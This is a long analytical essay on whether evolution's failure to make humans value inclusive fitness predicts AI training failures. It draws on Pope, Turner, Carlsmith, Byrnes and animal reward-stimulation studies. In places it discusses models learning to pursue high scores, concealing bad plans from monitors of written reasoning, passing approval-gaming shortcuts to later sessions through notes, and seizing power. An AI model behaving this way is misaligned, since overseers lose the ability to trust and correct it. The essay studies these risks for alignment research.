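One machine-learning method caused a tenfold rise, which suggests that none of these figures was very secure. But Pope's conclusion about inclusive fitness does not depend on them, because even a genome that could find every concept in an ancestor's brain would not have found a concept of fitness. Turner's argument matters more for concepts that ancestors did have, such as kinship and death.

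Genes may also influence these concepts indirectly. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory, doubts that people have an innate fear of death but thinks genes could produce that fear through learning. The rats that sought salt water when they lacked salt seem to be an example of this. Another proposal is that the genome could store a few compressed images of trees and later strengthen whichever neurons respond most to them. Both methods need something the senses can recognise, such as the taste of salt or the typical shape of a tree, and inclusive fitness has no look or taste of its own.

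### Four conditions and the grandchildren objection

*Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, a post on training language models to be kind, lists what selection would have needed to make people care about fitness. People would sometimes have had to want fitness and plan for it, carry out their plans, and leave more descendants as a result. Genes would also have had to affect the strength of this tendency. The author thinks the first condition was not met, so the others never applied.

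Another participant in the discussion objected that early humans could count their grandchildren and compare the number with their neighbours'. That number is a very good proxy for fitness. If lacking the concept of fitness was the only obstacle, people should have evolved to plan mainly for grandchildren.

| Condition | Inclusive fitness | Surviving grandchildren |
|---|---|---|
| People sometimes want it and plan for it | No, because they lacked the concept | Probably |
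| They carry out the plans | Did not arise | Probably, as far as they could plan decades ahead |
| The plans leave them more descendants | Did not arise | Unknown |
| Genes affect how strongly people want it | Did not arise | Unknown, though they may act through feelings about babies and kin |

The post's author replied that selection had probably given people some desire for surviving grandchildren. The objector admitted that having a couple felt better than having none, but thought a hundred would be worse than two. The objector added that wanting to read books guided daily life far more, and claimed that someone who cared only about the number of grandchildren would have higher fitness today and probably would have in the ancestral environment too.

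The claim about today is convincing, given how many men pass up the chance to donate sperm. The claim about the past is much less certain. Unlike someone who simply liked friends, food and a good reputation, someone who wanted only grandchildren would have had to work out that these things lead to grandchildren, and would have lost out whenever the reasoning went wrong. Limited intelligence and limited time for thinking, which the objector also lists as possible explanations, would have made planning for grandchildren less useful.

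The other explanations are that selection can only modify existing mechanisms, and that genes may influence goals too indirectly for a small genetic change to strengthen the desire for grandchildren. In the simple model, a heritable motive that raised reproduction by 10 per cent would have spread within a few thousand years, and human ancestors had far longer than that. Either an overriding desire for grandchildren did not help much, or no likely mutation produced one.

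In reply, the author conceded that if people did want grandchildren, one of the later conditions must have failed. The missing-concept theory would then be consistent with what happened but wouldn't explain it better than other theories. Pope's argument explains why nobody wanted inclusive fitness itself, but not why people care only moderately about something close to it that they could understand.

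Grandchildren would also have been a proxy for fitness. People would have counted a baby swapped at birth as a grandchild, because they could not tell the difference. Today they might count a child whose DNA doctors had replaced.

### Language models learn the concepts first

In a critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that making people care about inclusive fitness "wasn't even an option" for natural selection. Language models, by contrast, learn concepts from human text before reinforcement learning begins. An AI has to understand helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty early in its development, and Carlsmith thinks this makes such concepts more likely to shape its motives. Hubinger and colleagues had already written in 2019 that evolution seemed to differ from machine learning because it had to specify the brain through DNA.

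Carlsmith adds that an AI can know what these concepts mean without being motivated by them. He also thinks it quite plausible that current AI systems have strange motives, if they have any. Researchers who look inside models often find representations that people can understand, but he warns that this evidence is selective, because researchers are more likely to notice and report the representations they recognise.

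The post on kindness suggests how developers might use a concept that the model already has. Reinforcement strengthens whatever processes produced the rewarded answer. Developers could therefore begin with a dialogue in which one person is very kind, and have the model write that person's next reply. If the model writes a good reply by drawing on its understanding of kindness, the reward may strengthen that understanding as a guide to its behaviour. If it gives the same reply after reasoning about which answer will satisfy the developers, training strengthens that reasoning and whatever goal motivates it. The post therefore proposes doing this training while the model is still too weak to reason strategically about it.

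A model that has learned many concepts avoids the obstacle Pope describes, whether the goal is good or bad. A language model learns from human text what kindness is, but it also learns what approval, tests and high scores are. It might therefore learn to want a high score, whereas an ancestral human could not have wanted inclusive fitness.

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent has more freedom to find such alternatives. Selection had to fit everything it built into about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes. Genes could not hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, so the simpler way to make people look honest was sometimes to make them care about honesty. Gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns. A model can learn to predict what a friendly person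 says without becoming friendly, just as it can predict drunken speech without being drunk.

If they are right, the small genome that made concern for inclusive fitness so hard to evolve may also have helped make people sincere. But this shows only that a model can imitate friendliness without caring about anyone. A model that has learned to predict both friendly and unfriendly people might behave like either after further training, and we can't tell which from the size of its network.

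### People who learn the concept late

Defenders of the classical argument can reply that many people now understand inclusive fitness and still do not adopt it as a goal. Soares writes in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that they regularly trade it off against other things they value. One reader of the 2025 book raised the missing-concept objection online and got the reply that knowing about fitness does not stop anyone wanting ice cream. The reader agreed, but the objection was that selection could have acted on a wish for fitness if people's brains had contained the concept while selection was shaping them.

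A biology student who learns Hamilton's rule at twenty already has friends, tastes and ambitions, and her reward circuitry does not respond to the rule. If she goes on living as before, that shows that learning an objective does not by itself replace the motives a person already has. We still wouldn't know what would happen if a process rewarded people for serving fitness from an age at which they understood it. Selection has not had time to act on people who understand the rule either, since Hamilton published it in 1964, only two or three generations ago.

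The biology student is a good precedent for an AI model that finishes training with settled goals and only afterwards learns what its developers had been rewarding. Developers could not expect learning this to change the model's goals. The student is a poor precedent for a model that understands kindness before anyone begins to reward it for being kind.

### Easier targets

In his exchange with Nora Belrose under Pope's post, Wei Dai asked why human learning aims at things like food and sex, when pursuing them must sometimes have lowered fitness even in the ancestral environment. He thought that fitness itself, or a better proxy for it, was probably too hard to specify and instil. The easier targets were good enough until birth control, pornography and processed food arrived. His argument can be read as a warning that developers who cannot instil what they really want may also settle for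 something that works only until conditions change.

Belrose answered that fitness is an unusually difficult goal for any agent, because its results are rare and mostly come after the agent's death. Evolution instead gave people goals that are easy to learn because feedback is frequent, and she took this as a sign that alignment should be easy.

She is right that fitness is a harder goal than most goals developers have for an assistant. A rater can judge within seconds whether an answer is polite. Her argument accounts for why easy goals take hold, but it doesn't show that they are the goals developers need. Nobody can tell within seconds whether advice will prove good for the user ten years later. If raters reward advice that sounds good, frequent feedback will only make the assistant learn that proxy faster.

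Some of what developers intend may also be hard to form a concept of. Pope argued that people usually value things that are easy to form concepts of, so AI should not face the obstacle that kept people from valuing fitness. Dai objected that he and many others value philosophy and doing what is right, which even professional philosophers find mysterious or disagree about. He asked how developers could make an AI value the right version of these things when there are many competing ideas of them. A language model can learn all of these ideas from its training text, but the text does not establish which is correct.

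Even an everyday concept may not be exact enough. In the discussion of the post on kindness, one critic used "pseudo-kindness" for a proxy that overlaps with kindness in today's models but would have nothing to do with it if a superintelligence pursued it. An example is acting so that users rate the answers as kind. The critic expects training to reinforce one of these proxies, because there are many of them and real kindness is complicated. The author replied that large models predict people so well that they must have a fairly detailed idea of kindness, but agreed that a small error in that idea could be fatal if a superintelligence maximised it.

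The author would therefore rather train for corrigibility. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of corrigibility might still recognise that seizing resources would violate it, and so avoid the extreme plans in which small errors do the most damage. The critic thought that corrigibility has misleading proxies too, and that an AI might recover from only a narrow range of errors.

Carlsmith also prefers an easier target. He wants developers to build AI systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power, rather than an AI whose values are so good that it could safely run the world without correction. He thinks AI systems could do this even if their motives were rather strange. Like selection in Dai's account, this plan replaces a goal that is too hard with one that may be good enough. But developers can choose their target by asking what would prevent a disaster, whereas the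 targets that selection arrived at only had to work in the past. Whether Carlsmith's plan succeeds depends on how the AI behaves when it first has a real chance to seize power.

### How much of the classical argument survives

The weak reading still holds, since it needs only one counterexample. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also accepts it, and says it is the most anyone can conclude from evolution.

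The strong reading loses most of the support it had from inclusive fitness. Let A be the claim that training usually fails to instil an objective even when the learner has a concept of it, and B the claim that it usually succeeds in that case. Let E be the fact that people do not pursue inclusive fitness. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | E)/P(B | E) = [P(A)/P(B)] × [P(E | A)/P(E | B)]

If ancestral humans could not have valued fitness, E was practically certain under both A and B. The last ratio is then about 1, so E doesn't favor A over B.

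People's moderate interest in grandchildren is some evidence for A, because our ancestors had the concept of a grandchild. Suppose the probability of such interest is 90 per cent if A is true and 60 per cent if B is true. Someone who began with even odds between A and B should then consider A 60 per cent likely. These figures are invented, but the probability under B should not be very low, because genes may have had no easy way to strengthen the wish for grandchildren, and planning for them may not have increased fitness.

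Yudkowsky's own explanation in 2007 also counts against a general conclusion. He wrote that selection failed to make people care about fitness mainly because evolution is "stupid in an absolute sense", and also because early brains could use only short-term desires. By contrast, he said a human engineer could have rebuilt the whole system around the goal of fitness. AI developers have less control than that engineer, since they do not write a model's motives by hand. Gradient descent also works by small changes to what is already there, though in a language model that includes a concept of kindness.

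The human case is still a fair warning about any objective that an AI cannot represent while its motives are forming, which could include the parts of what developers want that nobody has yet defined. But a language model understands honesty and obedience to instructions before reinforcement begins, so the fact that selection didn't make people value inclusive fitness is not a reason to expect training to fail to make the model value these.

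## Which part of AI training corresponds to evolution, and which to a lifetime?

The classical argument compares gradient descent with natural selection. Researchers have matched AI training to human history in at least two other ways, and in each, people's indifference to fitness is a warning about a different problem.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, prefers an analogy he calls "genome = code". In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he compares the genome to the code that engineers write to train a network. A person's lifetime corresponds to the training run, and an adult's way of thinking and acting to the trained network. Natural selection has no counterpart in this analogy, because engineers write the code on purpose.

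In the classical version of the analogy, which Hubinger and colleagues set out in 2019, the trained network corresponds to the human brain, and a lifetime corresponds to whatever the network does once it is running. The biologist Steven Frank starts from biology and reaches nearly the same mapping in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (2026). He treats selection as the optimiser, the connections between genes as parameters, a species' past environments as training data and new environments as test data.

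In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman also compares gradient descent to evolution, but gives human learning a more specific counterpart, in-context learning. A language model learning in context picks up facts or skills from its prompt while its parameters stay the same.

| In people | Genome as code | Classical version | Prompt as lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Engineers designing the code | Gradient descent | Gradient descent |
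| Genome | Training code | Parameters | Parameters |
| Learning within a lifetime | The training run | What the trained system does | Learning from the prompt |
| An adult | The trained network | The trained system in use | The model well into a conversation |

Buckman points out that pretraining uses far more text than anyone could read, and that teaching a network a new skill by gradient descent takes a large dataset and can ruin its other skills. A person can learn from an explanation or a handful of examples, and so can a model when they are in its prompt. He adds that, under some simplifying assumptions, the average change in a trait under selection follows the gradient of fitness.

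Byrnes bases his argument on how engineers work. As of 2021, people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, and he expected them to keep doing so, because such algorithms rest on simple principles but take a lot of computation to run. A search that imitated evolution would have to let each candidate algorithm learn for weeks or months before changing it slightly. He says he has no idea which way of building AI would be safer.

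These arguments are mostly about how systems acquire skills. To learn about motives from the human case, we need to know which process shapes motives and how directly it does so.

### Two levels of learning

Human evolution is an example of two-level optimisation, in which a slow outer process selects learning systems that each run a faster inner learning process. Write g for a genome and θ for the state of the brain that grows from it. Each experience e changes the brain by a rule U that the genome helps to set:

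θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, eₜ; g)

The person dies after a vast number of these changes, and θ disappears. Selection then makes some versions of g slightly more common, according to how many offspring their carriers left. What a mother has learned may help her raise more children, but it doesn't change the genes she gives them.

Ordinary network training does not have this outer level. Gradient descent changes θ itself, and each step builds on the previous one. This is Pope's main reason for thinking that training resembles learning within a lifetime. If a network gives a cruel answer during training, gradient descent can alter the parameters that produced it, whereas selection can at most make a cruel man's genes a little rarer.

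The genome is also too small to hold what a brain learns. Byrnes compares its size with the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, which has more than 100 trillion synapses. After a reader corrected him, he added that the synapse count overstates how much an adult brain stores, but he still thinks almost all of a person's knowledge has to come from learning.

In his 2023 essay, Pope estimated how much faster the inner process runs. If a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers a conservative figure, and a generation lasts 20 years, the number of updates in one brain for each step of selection is

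2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365.25 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

Most animals lose all of this learning when they die, but human culture lets some of it survive. Pope supposes that only one part in 10,000 does, which would still make culture advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. He thinks this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly, and he sees no similar supply of wasted learning that AI could start using.

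The estimate of two updates a second is a guess, and nobody knows how one change in a brain compares in size with one step of selection. But the contrast would hold even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand. The two-level machine learning method that Pope discusses used 10 to 40 times as much computation on its inner loop as on its outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance with almost no inner loop.

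According to Pope, a developer who wanted to repeat the human outcome by the same mechanism would have to build an inner learner whose objective left out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process had, and let it run without supervision. He considers this an obviously dangerous design.

### Contraception and separate training runs

People who cite contraception as a warning about AI usually treat ancestral life as training and modern life as deployment. Pope objects that each modern person starts as a new learner and grows up in modern surroundings, so ancestral and modern people are separate training runs of much the same design on different data. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, was a single network that ran past the coin when researchers moved it after training.

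A woman who grows up where contraception is easy to get learns her values under those conditions. Her reward circuitry responds to sex and affection whether or not she has a child, and she comes to value them. When she takes the pill, she is acting on what she learned from those rewards, not carrying old habits into unfamiliar conditions.

Pope's claim fits less well for people who were already adults when a new contraceptive method appeared. A woman of 35 who took the pill when it went on sale in the United States in 1960 had formed her motives without it, so she was a single learner meeting something new. But her choice need not have surprised anyone who knew what she wanted, because the pill gave her more control over when she had children, and older methods had already given some couples some control. Her behaviour could depart from fitness and still be consistent with what her experience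 had taught her to want.

Contraception is therefore mainly evidence of a gap between fitness and human reward circuitry, and only weak evidence of a gap between that circuitry and what people learn to value. Frank's mapping captures something that Pope's claim misses, because the reward circuitry formed in past environments and had changed very little by the time people encountered new ones. People's more specific motives, however, continue to form in the new environment.

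If Byrnes's correspondence is right, the gap between fitness and reward circuitry is like the gap between what engineers want and the reward they program. Contraception then suggests that a reward that matched the engineers' wishes under familiar conditions may stop matching them, even while the network continues to learn correctly from it. This is a precedent for an AI that understands its engineers' intentions without caring about them. Contraception is a precedent for an AI that doesn't care about its training objective only if gradient descent corresponds to selection.

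Pope also stresses that selection never corrects a learner during its lifetime. If a couple decide not to have children, selection doesn't adjust their brains to change their minds. The only effect is that the next generation has fewer copies of their genes. By contrast, developers who see a network going wrong can retrain that same network.

Mowshowitz disputes the idea that selection leaves culture unsupervised. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, he writes that poor reproduction has always limited a culture's growth. Monastic forms of religion, for example, stayed small. He thinks, though he gives no figures, that selection kept culture closer to fitness when culture changed slowly, and has fallen behind now that culture changes fast relative to human generations. If he is right, selection supervised people too slowly, and developers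 could have the same trouble with a system that changes faster than they can check it.

### New models as new generations

The claim about separate training runs does not reassure Mowshowitz. He argues that if much the same design can turn out so differently on different data, the result must depend heavily on the details of training. He adds that companies will keep training more capable systems with new methods and new data. Pope finds this baffling and asks where a system's character could come from, if not from its data, its training conditions and the way it learns.

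Pope's claim weakens contraception as evidence that a single trained network will change its behaviour in new conditions. But it also suggests a comparison he doesn't pursue, between a new AI model and a new human generation, since each is a fresh run. If developers reuse a reward that worked well for one model on a more capable model with many more ways to act, modern people are a fair precedent for what could go wrong, because reward circuitry that once led to large families now often leads to small ones.

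The two writers also disagree about how close a precedent has to be. Mowshowitz asked why an inner learner would need billions of times more optimisation, when being better at the things that matter would be enough. He also saw no reason developers would have to create it deliberately. Pope answered that he had listed conditions for repeating the human take-off by the same mechanism, not for every way AI could go wrong.

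Mowshowitz then imagined a different history, in which civilisation took millions of years to develop and people consciously worked to maximise their fitness. He argued that anyone who learned this had happened would surely change their expectations about AI, so the actual history must be evidence too. Pope thinks the imagined history is close to impossible. In his view, two-level optimisation made the human outcome almost certain, whether or not some general tendency pushes all optimisers the same way, so the outcome cannot show that such a tendency exists. Mowshowitz agreed that an outcome certain in advance would not be evidence, but said most people do not find the mechanism obvious until they have seen the outcome.

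That is a good reason to study evolution. But once we understand the mechanism, it is more useful to check whether AI training has a similar one than to count the features the two processes share.

### The prompt as a lifetime

Language models can learn from a prompt, an inner process that Pope's two-level comparison leaves out. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview Dwarkesh Patel published in October 2025, Karpathy, an AI researcher, called pretraining "crappy evolution" because it is a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot already built in. Patel objected that evolution gave people an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pretraining fills a network with knowledge and, separately, builds circuits that let it learn from a prompt and solve problems.

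Patel also compared how much a model can store per token during training and while reading a prompt. A version of Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so by his calculation its parameters can hold about 0.07 bits for each token of training text. When the model reads a prompt, it uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, roughly 35 million times as much. The difference resembles that between a genome, which keeps almost nothing of any one ancestor's experience, and a brain, which keeps much of its own. The figures measure storage space rather than useful information, but they support Buckman's view that reading a prompt and training on a text are very different kinds of learning.

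Buckman notes a weakness in his comparison. Large language models have more parameters than the human genome has letters, and a model begins a conversation knowing far more than a newborn. A reader replied that the functional part of the network may be much smaller. Even so, the weakness matters a great deal when the comparison is applied to motives, because a trained network already has the concept of honesty before it reads a prompt.

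A prompt also lacks the reward that shapes a human life. Over decades, a person's reward circuitry keeps changing what she wants, whereas a language model's parameters stay fixed while it reads a prompt. The prompt can give the model a task or a character to imitate, but the model relies on what training left in its parameters to take it up. Karpathy suspects that networks may run something like a small gradient descent inside their layers as they read, and he described research that found signs of this in a network fitting lines to points. Even if they do, that would be a way of finding patterns in the prompt, and would not show that the model was acquiring lasting motives. In its effect on motives, a long prompt is more like a week of adult life than a childhood.

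Byrnes thought the evolution analogy might hold if gradient descent produced a network that started with a great deal of knowledge and could extend it indefinitely without further training. In 2021 he considered this unlikely, for two reasons. Training puts little pressure on a network that already knows the answers to learn how to find them, and engineers would have to solve the central problem of building understanding in two different ways, once in gradient descent and again inside the network. He noted that GPT-3 could work some things out but could take in only a limited amount of text.

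Networks have since moved some way towards Byrnes's exception. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel that trained models with room for a million tokens learn and adapt very well within that space (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). His company sells such models, and a million tokens is still a limit. But learning from a prompt is now too important to leave out of a comparison between AI and people.

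### Long chains of reasoning

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A commenter on Pope's 2023 essay asked whether this restored the two levels. The model reasons for a long time before gradient descent updates it, and the commenter thought very long chains on hard problems came close to meeting Pope's three conditions.

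If a model writes a million tokens between training updates, and each token counts as an inner step, the number of steps Pope assigns to a human generation is still about 1,260 times larger. If Mowshowitz is right that the exact ratio doesn't matter, how well training supervises the reasoning is more important.

Another commenter answered that training can act on the contents of a chain, whereas selection cannot write an organism's experiences into its offspring's genes. The policy-gradient formula shows how this works even when the reward depends only on the final answer. A chain's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the update for a chain of n tokens is proportional to

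R[∇log π(a₁) + ∇log π(a₂) + … + ∇log π(aₙ)]

where R is the reward and π(aₖ) is the probability that the model gave to token aₖ after everything before it. If the answer earns a positive reward, the update pushes up the probability of every token in the chain, including those in which the model chose its approach. A parent's successful reasoning has no such effect on her children's genes.

A pass-or-fail reward, however, carries at most one bit of information, whether the chain of thought has 20 tokens or 20,000. When a chain passes, training strengthens all its steps, whether they were useful, useless or dishonest. Over many chains, training will weed out steps that make success less likely, but not steps that make no difference or help the model cheat. Pretraining corrects the network at every token. In this respect, reinforcement learning on long tasks is more like natural selection, which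 depended on how many offspring an organism left over its whole life.

The commenter who defended the distinction added that a model does not begin each chain of thought as a blank slate, because it already represents human values, which a baby still has to learn. But the commenter also expected developers to replace written reasoning with internal numerical states, since human language is not the best medium for every problem. Developers could then no longer read a model's thoughts to reward or penalise them. The commenter thought training on the contents of chains was a bad idea anyway. A model penalised for writing down a bad plan might stop writing it down but still follow it.

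### Agents that remember

In October 2025, Karpathy complained to Patel that you couldn't just tell an AI agent something and have it remember. An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, often using other software. Developers can work around this by letting agents save notes in files and read them in later sessions. In early 2026, deployed agents still ran on fixed parameters, so their lasting memory was stored text.

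Notes of this kind preserve for later sessions what an inner learner worked out and would otherwise lose, roughly as culture did for later generations. Pope saw little wasted learning in AI because a training run keeps what it gains from each step, but that reasoning does not cover what a deployed model works out in a conversation and then loses. Nobody has estimated how much useful learning is lost this way, so notes might speed up progress slightly or a great deal.

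Notes can also pass goals to later sessions. An agent may record that a shortcut gets tasks approved, and later sessions may follow that advice even though gradient descent never reinforced it. This is the closest thing in current systems to an inner process that the outer process does not supervise. But developers can read and delete the notes, whereas natural selection involved no such oversight of human traditions.

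If agents changed their own parameters as they worked, deployment would continue the training run, and the lifetime comparison would fit much better. Byrnes considers this kind of learning a likely route to human-level AI and puts human learning in the same category. With such learning, developers would no longer choose most of the experiences that shaped the system, a difficulty parents also face.

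### Matching the stages

Amodei told Patel that pretraining and reinforcement learning both lie between human evolution and learning on the spot. He placed learning from a prompt between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He was explaining why models need so much data, and these in-between placements are reasonable for that purpose. Explaining where a model's motives come from requires a separate answer for each stage.

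Byrnes's correspondence fits the design stage, when developers choose the architecture, the learning rule and the reward. These choices do for a network what the genome does for a brain, and contraception illustrates the risk of choosing the reward badly.

Pretraining has no good human counterpart. Like evolution, it draws on far more experience than any individual has and supplies abilities that the system uses in everything it does later. But it puts concepts directly into the network, as learning does in a brain, and it trains the network to predict what people write rather than to get anything for itself.

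The lifetime comparison is strongest for reinforcement learning on short tasks. Reward arrives soon after an action and changes the same network that acted, and that network already has many concepts for its motives to form around. The comparison to evolution fits somewhat better on long tasks with a single reward at the end, because many different ways of thinking can earn the same score.

Once a company deploys a model with fixed parameters, Buckman's comparison is a good guide to how the model picks up new facts and skills, but a poor one to its motives. Those come mostly from training, and partly from any goals in its instructions and notes.

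## What learning within a lifetime predicts

If Pope is right that reward shapes an AI much as it shapes a person, the best precedent for how an AI would relate to its training objective is how people relate to their own reward circuitry. Turner points out that neuroscientists know how to stimulate this circuitry directly, and some could probably have it done to themselves, but they don't. An AI could therefore still understand its training objective without caring about it, but the forecast of what it would care about instead differs from the one based on evolution.

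### Reward as a cause of motives

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that people confuse two roles for reward. Engineers often treat it as a measure of how good an outcome is, and assume that a clever enough agent will adopt that measure as its goal. But in policy-gradient training, reward only changes how likely the agent is to act the same way again. In a 2026 talk about reward in human psychology, de Font Reaulx described a similar puzzle. Whatever serves as reward in people should be simple enough to be an innate learning signal, but it should also be what people ultimately try to achieve, a requirement that Turner drops.

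He accepts that a person can come to seek reward for its own sake. Suppose a woman eating pizza with her friends has been thinking about how strongly pizza would activate her reward circuitry. The reward strengthens that thought, and after many such evenings she might start to make choices for the sake of reward. But the reward also strengthens her ordinary thoughts about her friends and the way to the pizza shop.

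Textbook theorems seem to contradict him, because they prove that some learning methods end up maximising reward. One such method, value iteration, gives every situation s a value,

V(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

where r is the immediate reward for action a, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Repeating the calculation carries a large reward back to situations far away from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cocaine is worth 1,000 and is 20 steps away, and that γ is 0.99. Its value here is 1,000 × 0.99²⁰, or about 818, so the learner ignores a pizza worth 10 and sets off for the cocaine. Turner replies that the conditions for such theorems do not hold in the real world. An AI that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself, so a capable learner will not explore that thoroughly. Someone who has never tried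 cocaine has had no reward from it to carry back.

But Turner's essay mainly covers learners that do not plan with a model of the world, and people do plan. They can hear that cocaine is intensely rewarding and go looking for it. Byrnes explains that a planner judges the future by what she wants now. In his example, someone who wants lots of raspberries to be eaten has a reason to avoid addictive drugs, because they might stop her caring about raspberries.

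### Dogs and the reward button

Pope expects people's values to have a lot in common with the experiences they found rewarding. Someone who grew up with dogs and was affectionate towards them probably doesn't want a future in which dogs are extinct or suffer greatly. Pope thinks this would remain true if that person gained enormous power over the future. He is less sure it would hold for everyone, since many people would harm themselves by recklessly altering their own minds.

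His other example is the reward button that most people would refuse to press because it would kill someone they love. Pope counts this as a failure to pursue reward, because people keep acting on values they learned earlier even when something else would bring far more reward in the new situation. He says he is not arguing that people are aligned with their reward, or that aligning an AI will be easy. But a developer might welcome this kind of failure, because an AI that had learned to care about its users would refuse to hurt them for a higher score.

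The button example shows that love can outweigh reward, but it does not show that people are indifferent to reward. Turner also gives an example that involves no killing. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. Under his own test, an agent pursues reward if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, so people come close to counting as pursuing reward when they eat pizza. However, he does not think that pleasure is the same as the brain's reward signal, and says he doesn't know how the two are related. People also treat some values very differently from pizza, and few dog owners would let their dog die in exchange for the pleasure of its company.

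The dog example also sets a low standard. People who love dogs bred pugs that struggle to breathe. An AI that cared about humans in the same way would not wipe them out, but it might change them to suit its own tastes.

### Animals that can reward themselves

Experimenters have given many animals something like Pope's button. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, the practice began when James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received electrical stimulation deep in its brain. He and Peter Milner then let the rat trigger the stimulation itself, and the rat worked for it energetically and persistently. *Dopamine and Beyond* reports that rats pursue such stimulation over food and water.

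In some older experiments, rats that had to choose between brain stimulation and food chose stimulation even when they starved as a result. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* recounts these findings and reports an experiment that stimulated rats continuously for up to six weeks. The rats lost some weight at first but regained it. The experimenters took this to refute the idea that stimulation overrides the need to eat. But their rats did not control the current, so they never had to choose between it and food. The result suggests that the earlier rats starved because they chose stimulation over food, rather than because stimulation itself ruined their health.

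*Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013) found evidence that mice pressing a lever were not simply acting out of habit, and their behavior was close to pursuing reward for itself. The mice learned to press for laser light that activated neurons releasing dopamine, a chemical central to learning from reward. They received no food or other natural reward. Animals that press for food slow down as they fill up, but these mice did not. When the experimenters changed the number of presses required for each stimulation, the mice adjusted how fast they pressed, as though they were trying to keep the stimulation at a certain rate.

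Not every animal prefers direct brain stimulation when it has an alternative. In *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards* (Pascoli, Python and colleagues, 2026), 68 well-fed mice chose between a drop of fat solution and a brief stimulation of their dopamine neurons. Of these, 27 preferred the fat, 13 preferred the stimulation, and 28 had no clear preference. The researchers then raised the stimulation from 2 bursts to 30 for 27 of the 68 mice. Fourteen switched to the stimulation, seven had preferred it all along, and six still preferred the fat. Most animals can therefore prefer direct brain stimulation to food if the stimulation is strong enough.

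The same experiment also suggests that values are hard to predict from reward alone. The brief stimulation released similar amounts of dopamine in mice that liked it and mice that didn't. The mice differed in how strongly their dopamine neurons had come to respond to the cue announcing each option. The difference in these responses had a correlation of 0.55 with the mouse's later preference.

Rats offered cocaine are less inclined to choose the artificial reward. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* (Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues, 2010) compared intravenous cocaine with water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. When only one was available, 29 rats would work about twice as hard for a dose of cocaine as for a sweet drink. When they had to choose, only five preferred cocaine. The extra work seems to have come from the drug's stimulant effect, because other rats did not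 work harder for cocaine when they had to wait ten minutes after each reward. In a further experiment, rats chose the two equally often only when sweet water required about eight times as many lever presses as cocaine.

Looking back over five years of their experiments, Cantin and colleagues found that only 16 of 184 rats preferred cocaine to saccharin. Even among the heaviest past users, the share was below 15 per cent. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* reports that larger doses did not overcome the preference for saccharin. Cocaine raises dopamine to abnormally high levels compared with ordinary rewards, so a rat that simply maximised dopamine should have chosen it. But sweetness also activates reward circuitry, and a rat's reward may not consist only of dopamine, so these rats may still have been choosing what rewarded them most.

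The available alternative also matters. In earlier experiments, the chance to meet another rat reduced rats' use of heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine. But in *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, rats almost always chose alcohol over company. Punishment also affects individuals differently. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* describes mice that could stimulate their own dopamine neurons but received a foot shock with every third stimulation. Some soon cut back, while others carried on.

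These experiments rule out any general law that learners ignore reward. They are weaker evidence against Turner's explanation of why people refuse such rewards, because that explanation depends on foresight. The animals had already experienced the stimulation or the drug before they had to choose, and a rat cannot consider beforehand what addiction would do to it. Turner recommends keeping the reward button away from an AI until the AI can understand what pressing it would do, as parents keep cocaine away from a baby.

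That advice may be hard to follow in AI training, where a system makes a huge number of attempts. If it has a probability p of stumbling on a way to trigger reward directly in any one attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one occurrence in a million attempts is about 63 per cent. Much of the protection of a person who avoids addictive drugs comes from never having tried them, and an AI that makes this many attempts would have less of that protection.

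### Patients whose reward systems changed

Researchers rarely run such experiments on people. In 1963, Robert Heath's group at Tulane University reported putting electrodes into eight structures in one man's brain and giving him a lever and a button to stimulate them. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* treats this as a clear case of mind control. Patients whose treatment happens to affect their reward systems provide more acceptable evidence.

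*Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 people who had electrodes implanted to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Seven had elated phases of about two days after a change in settings, usually an increase in voltage. Most enjoyed these days and wished they had lasted longer, though two found their high spirits a bit too much. People evidently care about such feelings for their own sake, but we can't learn from the interviews what any of these patients would have given up to have more of them.

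Drugs that imitate dopamine, which doctors prescribe for Parkinson's disease, can create new compulsions. Gambling and hypersexuality are the most common, but *True vignettes* also describes a woman who became fascinated by vacuum cleaners. She bought four and looked at others whenever she went to a department store, even though she found her interest bizarre.

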